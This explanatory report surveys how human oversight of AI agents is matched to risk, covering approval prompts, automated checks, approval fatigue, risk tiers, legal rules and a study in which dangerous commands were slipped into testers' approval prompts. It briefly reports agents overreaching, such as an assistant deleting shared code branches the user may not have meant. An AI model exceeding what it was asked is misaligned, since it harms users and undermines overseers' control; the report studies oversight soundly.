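# Matching human oversight of AI automation to risk, and how users work around heavy controls

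## What oversight of AI automation consists of

Human oversight of AI automation is people watching, approving, correcting or stopping the work that an AI system does for them. It matters more now that many organisations use AI agents, which carry out several steps on their own and can edit files, send messages or make payments. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the practice to three older fields. In aviation, an operator had to prevent harm. In autonomous weapons, a person had to authorise the consequential act. In machine learning, people's responses were used to train the model. With AI agents, these duties often fall on the user who set the task and wants it finished.

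In one morning, an employee at an online shop might ask the shop's AI assistant to correct a typo on a help page, email a customer about a late parcel and refund another customer £80. Each request leads to at least one action, a single step that reads, changes, sends or spends something. If the shop's only rule is that every action needs approval, an approval prompt stops the assistant before each one, shows a one-line description and waits for a person to allow or refuse it.

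The prompt is too much for the typing error, since answering it takes longer than making the correction and anyone could restore the old wording in seconds. For the email, the prompt comes at the right moment, but a line such as "send email to customer" leaves out the wording and the address, where the risk lies. For the refund, the person needs to see the order, the amount and the payment history, and the shop may not want the employee who asked for the refund to be the only one who approves it. A looser rule that lets the assistant act and has someone check later suits the typing error but works worse for the email, because the customer will have read it before anyone checks.

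*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly points out that a "human in the loop" may set the goal, approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch the work, interrupt it, inspect the result or investigate an incident. Each role comes with different information, delays and workload.

### The controls, from lightest to heaviest

The table lists ten controls roughly in order of how much they interfere with the work, though a very narrow edit scope can restrict an AI system more than an approval prompt that everyone accepts.

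| Control | When a person sees the work | What a person can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Only on opening the record, usually after a problem | Whatever is still reversible by then |
| Review after the fact | After the action, on a schedule or by sample | Edits with a saved earlier version; not a sent email |
| Notice with time to cancel | Just before the action takes effect | Everything, until the time runs out |
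| Restricted edit scope | When setting the limits, not at each action | Changes inside the scope, if earlier versions exist |
| Draft-only output | When the work is ready, before release | Everything |
| Automated check | When the check blocks an action or passes it to a person | All of a blocked action; an allowed one only if reversible |
| Approval of a plan | Before the first action | Everything at that point; later steps need other controls |
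| Approval of each action | Immediately before each action | That action; earlier ones only if reversible |
| Approval by two people | Before the action, twice | The same, with a second chance to refuse |
| Prohibition | Never, unless someone does the task by hand | Nothing needs undoing |

Logging and after-the-fact review don't interrupt the work. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, recommends a log with the time, the user and the full details of every action and approval, plus before-and-after versions of documents. Such records are enough when someone can restore the work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists actions for which they are not enough, namely emails to outsiders, payments, changes to live databases and new code on live systems. If a risk assessment finds that the irreversible result of such an action would pose an unacceptable risk to health, safety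 or fundamental rights, someone must be able to intervene beforehand. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls a question that reaches the user after an irreversible act "notification rather than control". A notice that gives the user time to cancel the act barely counts as control. Roitman gives 30 seconds as an example, which helps only if someone is at the screen.

Restricted edit scope is a technical limit on which files, records or fields an AI system can change. The shop, for example, could let its assistant edit the text of help pages but give it no access to prices. This is among the most common controls. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found such limits in 16 of them and approval prompts in 15.

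Draft-only output is work that the AI system prepares but cannot send, publish or merge until a person releases it. For example, an email to a customer waits in a drafts folder, where an employee can read all of it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends generally preferring reversible options like this, including dry runs (trials without real effects), recycle bins instead of permanent deletion, and execution in stages.

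An automated check is a rule or model that allows or blocks an action in place of human approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. Claude Code can read and search without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder without one, because a person can review and reverse those edits using version control, software that keeps earlier versions of the code. A second model decides whether most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, may run. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks a human.

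Reviewing a plan lets people see all the proposed work at once. They seem to scrutinize plans more closely than single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual permission requests. However, the work can depart from the approved plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would then do.

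Requiring approval for each action closes that gap. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes software that pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and acts on it. Most systems that use approval do not require it for every action. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a research system in which people and agents share tasks, uses a model to determine which actions need a person's approval. Submitting a form, sending an email or making a purchase requires approval, but an ordinary search query does not.

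A second approver helps only if that person judges independently. Mitchell and colleagues propose an additional reviewer for consequential actions, and separately propose that nobody who benefits from an output should approve it. The strictest control is prohibition. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the check is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this must leave that mode or run the command personally.

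### Misses and false alarms

Any control that stops some actions and lets others through can make two kinds of error. A miss is a harmful action that goes ahead, and a false alarm is a harmless action that the control stops or sends to a person. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the control lets through, and the catch rate is the share that it doesn't. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops or sends to a person.

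The two rates have different denominators. If an assistant takes 10,000 harmless actions and 10 harmful ones, a control with a false-alarm rate of only 0.4% still produces 40 false alarms and at most 10 catches. Most of what reaches the reviewer is therefore harmless, even when the control is good.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the reviewer looks for cues that distinguish risky from normal behaviour. The reviewer may miss these cues because of a badly designed screen, too little time, or gaps in attention, motivation or training.

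Logging stops no actions, so it has no false alarms but misses every harmful action. Prohibition blocks everything in its category, including harmless actions, and misses nothing as long as it holds. Requiring approval for each action sends every harmless action to a person, so the false-alarm rate is 100% by definition, and the miss rate depends entirely on how carefully that person reviews each action.

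Reducing either false alarms or missed harmful actions usually increases the other. Anthropic measured this on its own two-stage automated check. The first stage, a quick filter told to block when in doubt, stopped 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' AI assistants. It missed 6.6% of 52 real cases of overreach, meaning actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. The second stage, a slower review of the actions the filter had flagged, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. This meant roughly 40 needless stops instead of 850, and about nine missed cases instead of three or four. The direction is clear, though the miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 cases.

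Which error matters more depends on the action. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) gives an example in which a false alarm makes the train brake unnecessarily and may cause only a delay, while a miss may mean a person is on the track. The paper also cites earlier findings that false alarms often harmed people's performance and their trust in automation more than misses did, though it expresses doubt that this holds for every task. If it does hold for approval prompts, a reviewer who has seen hundreds of harmless requests is more likely to let a harmful one through.

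### What human review costs

Review takes time and attention, and it delays the work. Time is the easiest of these to measure. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a letter to The Business Times, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate for one bank's customer-service agent. The estimate put human oversight at 70 to 75% of the agent's variable running costs and use of the AI model at 20 to 25%. It covers a single workflow and is reported second-hand by a vendor, and Pan expects the figures to differ elsewhere.

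Delay is the time that work is stopped while it waits for approval. A decision that takes ten seconds can hold up a task for an afternoon if the approver is in a meeting. In Roitman's sample program, the assistant waits five minutes for an answer and then skips the email. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that oversight can undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is its ability to work alone. *AI Agents Under EU Law* warns that a bottleneck tempts organisations to oversee less. It proposes software that tracks which steps depend on the action awaiting approval and carries on with the rest.

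Reviewers' attention is harder to plan for. To judge an action properly, a reviewer has to keep in mind the agent's goal, its plan, what it has already done and what could go wrong. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current interfaces do little to help with this. Attention also declines as prompts accumulate, an effect known as approval fatigue. Their position paper relies heavily on research into earlier kinds of automation and on users' own accounts, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

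Attention also differs from time and delay because using it on one approval leaves less for others. The minute an employee takes to approve the typing error doesn't affect the refund, but the attention it takes leaves less for reviewing the refund.

### Inattentive approval and workarounds

Heavy review can fail in two superficially similar ways. Inattentive approval means allowing an action without examining it. For example, the shop employee, at the fortieth prompt of the day, allows a refund of £800 on an £80 order, and the log shows a properly recorded approval. A workaround avoids the control altogether. The employee gives the assistant standing permission to issue refunds, and the prompts stop. The log then shows no approval, but the settings show the standing permission.

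*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) shows why the distinction matters. It analyses 290 reports of AI agents causing trouble with users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run everything without prompts, which is a workaround. In 31, the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts fit neither term, because even an attentive person could not have known what the approval would do.

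The reports cover cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show how common these problems are in ordinary use. The problems do seem to need different fixes. Reminding staff to concentrate does not restore prompts that have been switched off, and showing fewer prompts does not help if the remaining ones are unreadable.

### Proportionality, and the case for uniform review

The usual answer to these costs is the proportionality principle, under which controls should be stricter for actions that could do more harm or are harder to undo, and never weaker than the law requires. In practice this means sorting actions into risk tiers, so that actions with similar likely harm receive the same control. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes logging for low-risk reading, server checks for medium-risk operations, and fresh approval by the owner for external messages,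 payments, deletions, permission changes and software releases. For the shop, correcting the typing error would need only a page history and limits on what the AI can edit, the email would stay a draft until someone released it, and the refund would need approval, perhaps by two people above a certain amount.

There is a serious case for requiring a person to approve every action. The rule is simple enough that staff need no manual, and an auditor can compare the list of actions with the list of approvals. In a letter arguing for proportionate review, Pan accepts that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes.

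Above all, uniform review does not depend on sorting actions correctly by risk, which is difficult. Anthropic reports that a user asked an assistant to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a code base), and the assistant started deleting the shared copies, when the user may have meant only the local ones. The same command to upload code can be routine or a leak, depending on whether the destination is public. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), which sorts actions by reversibility and impact, acknowledges that overly coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are a burden to maintain. Sorting mistakes are also easy to miss, because an action wrongly sorted as low-risk never reaches a reviewer who might have noticed. Anthropic says that for someone who approves every action carefully, moving to its automated check is "arguably a regression".

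When every action gets the same review, reviewers must still decide at each prompt how closely to look, without a written rule and with whatever attention they have left. An auditor's comparison can show that someone responded to a prompt, but not how carefully they reviewed it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* therefore recommends that organisations measure whether reviewers detect problems and intervene well.

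The choice between uniform and proportionate review therefore probably depends on volume. For a shop with five refunds a day and little else to approve, uniform review takes very little effort and keeps its advantages. It works much less well for the programming tasks that Wang and colleagues describe, where a single request can set off dozens of prompts. Proportionate systems can also adopt some of uniform review's caution. *Magentic-UI* requires approval whenever the model is unsure, which favors false alarms over misses in doubtful cases but doesn't catch actions that the model confidently misjudges. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls where to set the line between approval and free running an unresolved research question.

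## Sorting actions by risk and finding the legal minimum

To choose suitable controls, an organisation first has to list each action its AI system can take, because one system often takes both harmless and harmful actions. The online shop's assistant reads orders and also sends money, and a single rating for the whole assistant would put the same control on both. The organisation then scores each action, places it in a risk tier and checks whether the law requires more than the tier does.

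### Scoring an action

An action's risk depends mostly on five properties: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, whether it would affect people outside the organisation, how sensitive the data is, and how likely the AI system is to get it wrong. The table gives an illustrative scale for a retailer. A bank or a hospital would choose different amounts and examples.

| Property | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
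|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | A few minutes' work to put right | A complaint, or a loss of up to £100 | A larger loss, or harm to someone's finances or safety |
| Reversibility | Staff can restore the earlier state | A correction repairs most of the damage | Permanent, or reversible only if an outsider cooperates |
| Effect on outsiders | None | One customer or supplier | Many people |
| Data sensitivity | Stock, prices, order status | Addresses, phone numbers, private messages | Payment, login or health data |
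| Likelihood of error | Under 1 in 100 in trials | 1 to 5 in 100 | More than 5 in 100, or no trials yet |

The highest score sets the tier. An action with four 1s and one 3 goes into tier 3, even though its average is only 1.4. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, also let a single top score decide the tier, and argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property. In one of their examples, a decision-support system that only gives advice averages 1.42 across twelve dimensions, but it goes into the highest tier because such systems may work with regulated medical or financial data.

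Each action should be scored as if nobody will review it. Some schemes instead count human control as part of the risk score. In ARC, a system that needs a person's approval for every action gets the lowest score for autonomy. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, draft guidelines from Singapore's financial regulator similarly include the degree of human oversight in the assessment of an AI system's risk. If approval lowers the score, an organisation may conclude that the action is low-risk and stop requiring approval. The approval may also reduce the risk very little. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval before doing something risky is about as risky as one that does it alone.

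The highest-score rule works least well for likelihood of error. If an assistant puts the wrong label on one internal note in ten, labelling scores 3, and every label waits for approval even though each mistake is trivial. The organisation would do better to fix the labelling or switch it off. The rule is more useful for new actions. An untested action starts at 3, so people approve it at first, and its score drops once there are results.

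Some circumstances should move an action up a tier, and the list should state them in advance. Common ones are:

- the edit goes to a live database instead of a test copy;
- the action changes many records at once;
- the amount is above a set limit;
- the recipient or the delivery address is new;
- the instruction came from something the AI system read, such as a customer's email, and no employee asked for it;
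- an earlier action makes this one more dangerous.

The live database is the clearest case. An employee can throw away a test copy with the wrong prices, but customers see and pay the live prices. The last item on the list is harder to check because it concerns a sequence of actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warns of actions that are safe individually but dangerous together. For example, changing a delivery address and sending a replacement parcel may each look routine, but together they can send the goods to a thief.

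Software has to check these circumstances when the agent acts, because a tool's name does not reveal them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a program that intercepts each request an agent makes to its tools and applies the user's rules. An AI model labels every tool from its name, description and accepted inputs. The model isn't given the details of a particular request, so it labels what the tool can do. A tool called "update record" would get the same label whether the agent was correcting a spelling or changing a price.

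No list will be complete, so the organisation also needs a default for unlisted actions. Yan's program prompts the user when no rule applies, when the labelling fails or when the model's label is uncertain. When several rules apply, it applies the strictest. *A Two-Dimensional Framework* similarly recommends blocking prohibited actions first, then letting permitted ones through and sending the rest to a person.

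The list also goes out of date. Liu and colleagues advise reassessing a system whenever its capabilities, tools or setting change. If a policy committee meets once a month, an agent may gain a new tool weeks before the committee can review it. In his letter to The Business Times, Pan says he asked a senior banker whether the bank could adjust an agent's permissions while the agent was working, to keep up with events. The banker found the question difficult and said it needed more study.

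### A retailer's service assistant

Suppose a retailer's customer-service assistant takes 100 actions a day: 50 look-ups, 30 edits to internal notes, 12 replies to customers, 6 refunds and 2 changes to account details. The scores below are illustrative and assume the retailer has run trials of all five types of action.

| Action | Per day | Severity | Reversibility | Outsiders | Data | Error | Tier | Control |
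|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up of an order | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Runs freely, with a log |
| Edit to an internal note | 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Runs freely within the notes field; staff check a sample |
| Reply to a customer | 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Draft-only output; an employee releases it |
| Refund | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Approval of each refund, with the order and payment history on screen |
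| Change to account details | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Approval of each change, after a check of the customer's identity |

Under this arrangement, 80 of the 100 daily actions run without human involvement, 12 wait as drafts, and 8 need approval. Employees see 20 items a day instead of 100.

The look-ups are in tier 1 only because the tool returns only order status. They would move to tier 2 if it also returned home addresses, and to tier 3 if it returned card details. The retailer can therefore lower an action's tier by limiting what the tool can access, which may cost less than reviewing fifty look-ups a day. The notes are in tier 1 because the software keeps earlier versions, customers never see the notes, and the assistant can't change any other field.

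The replies are harder to classify. A sent email can't be recalled, but a second message can correct most mistakes, so replies score 2 for reversibility. A reply that promises compensation or gives safety advice about a product should move to tier 3, because the customer may act on it before a correction arrives.

A wrong change to account details may do more damage than a wrong refund, even though such changes are rare and look clerical. Whoever controls the email address on an account can usually reset its password and order goods with the saved card. The approver therefore checks the customer's identity as well as the form of the request.

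A drawback of a cautious rule is that a £3 refund needs the same approval as a £90 one, because the retailer needs the customer's cooperation to get either back. A retailer could reasonably allow very small refunds without approval up to a daily total, but that decision depends on how much the reviews cost and how many bad refunds they catch.

### What published schemes sort

Published schemes differ most in what they put into categories. Feng and colleagues sort by the role of the user, and define five levels of autonomy:

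| Level | The user's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice or preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential step |
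| 5 | Observer | The user can watch the logs and switch the agent off |

They treat the level as a design decision separate from the agent's ability. To show this, they describe how one agent, with a fixed model and tools, would handle the same research request at each of the five levels. The scheme is useful for describing how involved a person is, but it doesn't determine how involved they ought to be. A single level would also fit the retailer's assistant badly, because employees are observers of its look-ups and approvers of its refunds.

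Feng and colleagues leave two problems at level 4 open: how to keep users from approving everything without thought, and how an agent can reliably identify which of its actions are consequential enough to need consent. A scored list deals with much of the second problem, because people make that judgement beforehand instead of the agent. Feng and colleagues also propose certificates in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may work. A certificate would lapse if the agent gained, say, a tool that can change a database, and the developer would have to apply again.

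OpenAI's scheme for Operator, a web-browsing agent released in January 2025, came closer to sorting actions. According to the system card, the safety document published with it, OpenAI graded tasks and the steps within them by how severe a mistake would be and how easily the user could reverse it. As a result, Operator refused some tasks, such as trading shares, and asked for confirmation before steps such as placing an order or sending an email. On certain sensitive sites, including webmail, it worked only while the user was watching. Feng and colleagues class it as a level 2 agent. In July 2025 OpenAI moved Operator's abilities into ChatGPT agent, which kept refusals, confirmations and supervised browsing. OpenAI closed the separate Operator site soon afterwards.

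ARC sorts whole systems into three tiers. An assessor scores a system from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including how much supervision it has, how many other systems it can reach and how long it keeps its memory. A 3 on any dimension puts the system in the top tier, as does level 5 on the five-level autonomy scale. The low tier requires documentation, basic oversight and audit logs. The middle tier adds limits on behaviour, a kill switch and closer monitoring. The top tier adds outside validation, continuous monitoring, regulatory reporting and sometimes board approval.

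When the highest score on any of twelve dimensions sets a system's tier, few systems end up in the low tier. Liu and colleagues work through seven typical kinds of agent and place four in the top tier, three in the middle and none in the low tier. A code-completion tool that only makes suggestions is in the middle because it remembers the session and sees internal code. Liu and colleagues say that averaging helps separate low from medium risk, but under their published rules it can't. A system needs a 1 on every dimension to count as low-risk, so a single 2 moves it up, whatever the average.

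The ARC example for payment agents, which carry out purchases, payments and claims, also shows how much the result depends on who fills in the form. The rubric gives "full transaction execution authority" a 3, but the example gives these agents a 1 for authority, the score for systems that only read or advise. It also scores their actions as fully reversible. The payment agent therefore ends up in the middle tier with the code-completion tool, when a 3 for either authority or reversibility would have put it in the top tier. The ARC paper describes its scores as illustrative and lists subjective scoring as a main limitation of the framework.

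### How far raters agree

If two employees would put the same action in different tiers, the tier says more about the employee than about the action. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, a statistic that removes the agreement to be expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If raters agree on 90% of items and would agree on 50% by guessing, kappa is 0.8.

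Yan collected 538 tools that AI agents can use and picked 120 for a test, including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people independently labelled each tool by the kind of action it performs, the sensitivity of its data and whether it affects anything beyond the user's own environment, such as other people or money. Agreement was high, with a kappa of .89 for data sensitivity and outside effect, and a Krippendorff's alpha of .88 for the kind of action, where a tool could have several labels. However, the annotators worked only from each tool's name, description and input form, without running the tools. They agreed about what the descriptions meant, but a description can be wrong or deliberately misleading.

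In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had three simulated reviewers, all played by an AI model, sort 125 actions by coding agents according to risk, as safe, needing approval, or blocked. Overall agreement was moderate (kappa = .52). The cautious and compliance-minded reviewers agreed fairly well (.71), but the pragmatic reviewer agreed less with both the cautious reviewer (.42) and the compliance-minded one (.47). The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 actions safe, while the cautious reviewer rated 45 safe. The majority view matched Turan's own labels 74% of the time.

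The .89 and .52 figures are not directly comparable because the two papers used different items and labels, and Turan deliberately chose hard cases, including disguised attacks and harmless commands that look alarming. More importantly, Turan instructed the simulated reviewers to take different attitudes to risk, which caused some of their disagreement. Agreement among real colleagues might be higher or lower.

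People will probably still agree more easily about an action's consequences than about its risk. Whether a refund sends money outside the company is a question of fact, which the action's description usually answers. Whether the refund is too risky to run without human review also depends on how often employees think the assistant is wrong, how bad they consider a £40 loss, and whether they would accept it, so two employees who agree about what the refund does can disagree about whether to allow it. Turan's results fit this explanation, since the reviewers differed mainly in how much risk they would tolerate.

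This suggests that an organisation should divide the work. Staff who know the process describe what each action does, using categories with written examples, and a manager who is accountable for losses decides once which scores lead to which control. People will still disagree about risk tolerance, but they will do so in one meeting that leaves a record, rather than each time someone answers an approval prompt. Having two people score each action separately and discuss the differences would also help, and might have caught the odd scores in ARC's payments example.

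AI models can draft the list. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions, the model's main label for the kind of action matched the human label 90% of the time, but its full set of labels matched only 69% of the time. Agreement was 86.9% on outside effect and 77.8% on data sensitivity. A person should therefore check the draft, especially the actions the model labels harmless, because a dangerous tool with that label may not trigger the rule meant for it. Labeling a harmless tool as dangerous usually causes only an unnecessary prompt or block.

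Clear categories don't guarantee that users will make good decisions. In Yan's experiment, most users who could set a standing rule for each category chose to be asked every time.

### Where the law sets a minimum

An organisation can add a column to its list for any legal duty and apply the duty or the tier, whichever is stricter. In most cases the duty depends on how a decision affects a person, and it makes little difference that an AI agent carried it out. Of the rules below, only the GDPR and the US federal memorandum impose duties in December 2026. The others take effect later or are voluntary.

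Article 14 of the **EU AI Act** requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and setting. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, override or ignore it, and stop it. For most remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

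Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. Neither article requires approval of every action.

Both articles were due to take effect in August 2026, but amendments postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Ordinary customer service is not on the list, but the retailer's assistant would probably be covered if it began to judge whether customers could afford to pay in instalments.

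Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person must still be able to get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

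Most of the retailer's 100 actions fall well short of that threshold. A dispute over a £40 refund would rarely count as significant, but the law lists automatic refusal of credit as an example. Closing an account for suspected fraud might qualify, depending on what the customer loses.

Article 22 can also apply when an employee accepts whatever the system recommends. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require human involvement to be more than a token gesture, and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Otherwise, the decision may still count as solely automated, and the organisation may be breaking the law even if its log shows that every decision was approved. The UK has since replaced its version of the article through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new version permits more automated decisions, with safeguards,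 but meaningful human involvement is still part of the test.

Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), opened a consultation on AI risk in November 2025. Its *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025) asked firms to keep an inventory of their AI systems and to assess each use for its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, they set out what supervisors expect of every financial institution and cover AI agents.

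None of these expectations applies yet. The sections on governance and risk assessment take effect on 7 October 2027, and institutions have until 7 October 2028 to meet the rest, according to the Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026) reports that the 2028 date covers human oversight.

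Under the guidelines, basic policies, such as a ban on entering confidential client information, are enough where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm to the firm, its customers or other stakeholders, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). The guidelines' examples of such work are drafting and proofreading emails, summarising internal meeting notes and designing marketing materials. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting need much stricter controls. The email example doesn't cover sending, so an agent that also sends the email needs a separate risk score for that action.

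**Singapore's runtime framework.** The guidelines deal with uses of AI. A separate July 2026 paper, which the regulator wrote with banks and technology companies, sets out Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework for individual actions. These include payments, trading orders and credit approvals, according to Fintech News Singapore. WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents* describes the framework as covering how to authorise an agent's actions, when to involve a person and what to record for each decision.

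SAFR exists because AI agents work so quickly. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that act faster than people can practically intervene, so software has to compare each proposed action with limits the institution set earlier. Sorting actions well matters more as a result, because a person sees only those that the limits send to them. SAFR is not a legal minimum, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation. *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reports that the regulator has released a free software version, which institutions can experiment with. The regulator plans to consult in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

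**Singapore's framework for agents in general.** Outside finance, Singapore relies on voluntary guidance. In January 2026, its media and technology regulator, IMDA, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Claw Times, crediting the law firm Mayer Brown, lists four aims: limit the risks at the outset, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and enable users to act responsibly. A May 2026 version added material on access controls, monitoring and human approval for agents in places such as warehouses, according to Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems*.

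An international group that met in Singapore the same month listed human oversight among ten principles for managing agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The list also includes least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. The group cautions that the evidence for the ten principles varies considerably.

**US federal agencies.** The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 governs the federal government's use of AI and doesn't bind private companies. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, after which an agency must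 stop using any high-impact system that falls short unless it has a waiver. The rules would cover a benefits office's use of an agent to suspend payments, but not its use of one to tidy meeting notes.

### Does mandatory oversight make poor systems acceptable?

All these rules assume that a person can improve what an AI system does, which Ben Green (2022) disputes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He compared the duties that 41 policies from several countries assign to human overseers with research on how people use algorithmic advice. People often follow bad advice and override good advice, and he found little evidence that they can perform those duties.

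Green's more serious charge is that the oversight requirement gives a false sense of security and protects the people who chose the system. When critics object to a government agency's plan to use an inaccurate or unfair algorithm, the agency answers that a human makes the final decision, then deploys the algorithm without fixing it. When the algorithm later harms someone, the official who approved the decision gets the blame, despite having had little chance of noticing the mistake.

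Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review that justification before the agency could adopt the system.

One reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) share many of Green's doubts, but they distinguish nine roles that a human may have, including treating the affected person with dignity, taking responsibility, and slowing a process down. Someone who loses a benefit may need an official to hear the case even if the official corrects few mistakes, so a low rate of corrections does not by itself show that the human is useless. But an official who approves hundreds of cases without reading them provides neither dignity nor accountability.

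Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, and wants institutions designed with this in mind. His remedies include collective decisions, limited terms and outside scrutiny of the overseers. He adopts much of Green's argument but keeps human oversight. Newer laws have moved slightly in the same direction. The AI Act explicitly mentions over-reliance and requires competent overseers with real authority. But being aware of over-reliance doesn't stop it, and Article 26 doesn't require organisations to show that their overseers catch anything.

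Green wrote about government decisions on people's liberty and benefits, where the right answer is often disputed. His argument is weaker for the retailer's refunds, because an approver can check the amount against the order within seconds and the retailer loses its own money on bad refunds. The argument is stronger for the account that the assistant proposes closing for suspected fraud, because the approver may see only a risk score, a mistake harms the customer, and the approval makes the decision look more considered than it was.

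His burden of proof is useful even where no law imposes it. Pan similarly says that banks should be able to explain what risk each human checkpoint controls. For the refunds, the retailer could write down that the approver should catch wrong amounts, duplicate payments and orders that don't belong to the customer, and make sure the screen shows the information needed to spot all three. If nobody can explain what an approval step is meant to catch, the retailer should change the step or choose a different control.

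## What reviewers do when approval requests are frequent

Writing down what an approver should catch helps only if the approver looks for it. The retailer's staff answer eight approval prompts a day and can probably check each one properly. Programmers who work with AI agents may answer dozens or hundreds a day, and much of the direct evidence on frequent prompts comes from them.

### How many dangerous commands people catch

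In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on this question alongside its decision to replace approval prompts with an automated check as the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester allowed it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

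The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also compared the two decisions on each command. It reports the totals and the cases where they disagreed, and the other figures in the table come from subtracting these numbers.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
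| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only six cases that the check missed. Adding these to the check's 937 would raise the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed level. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic also doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to insert the command. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were mostly the fastest clickers, haste would account for some of the drop.

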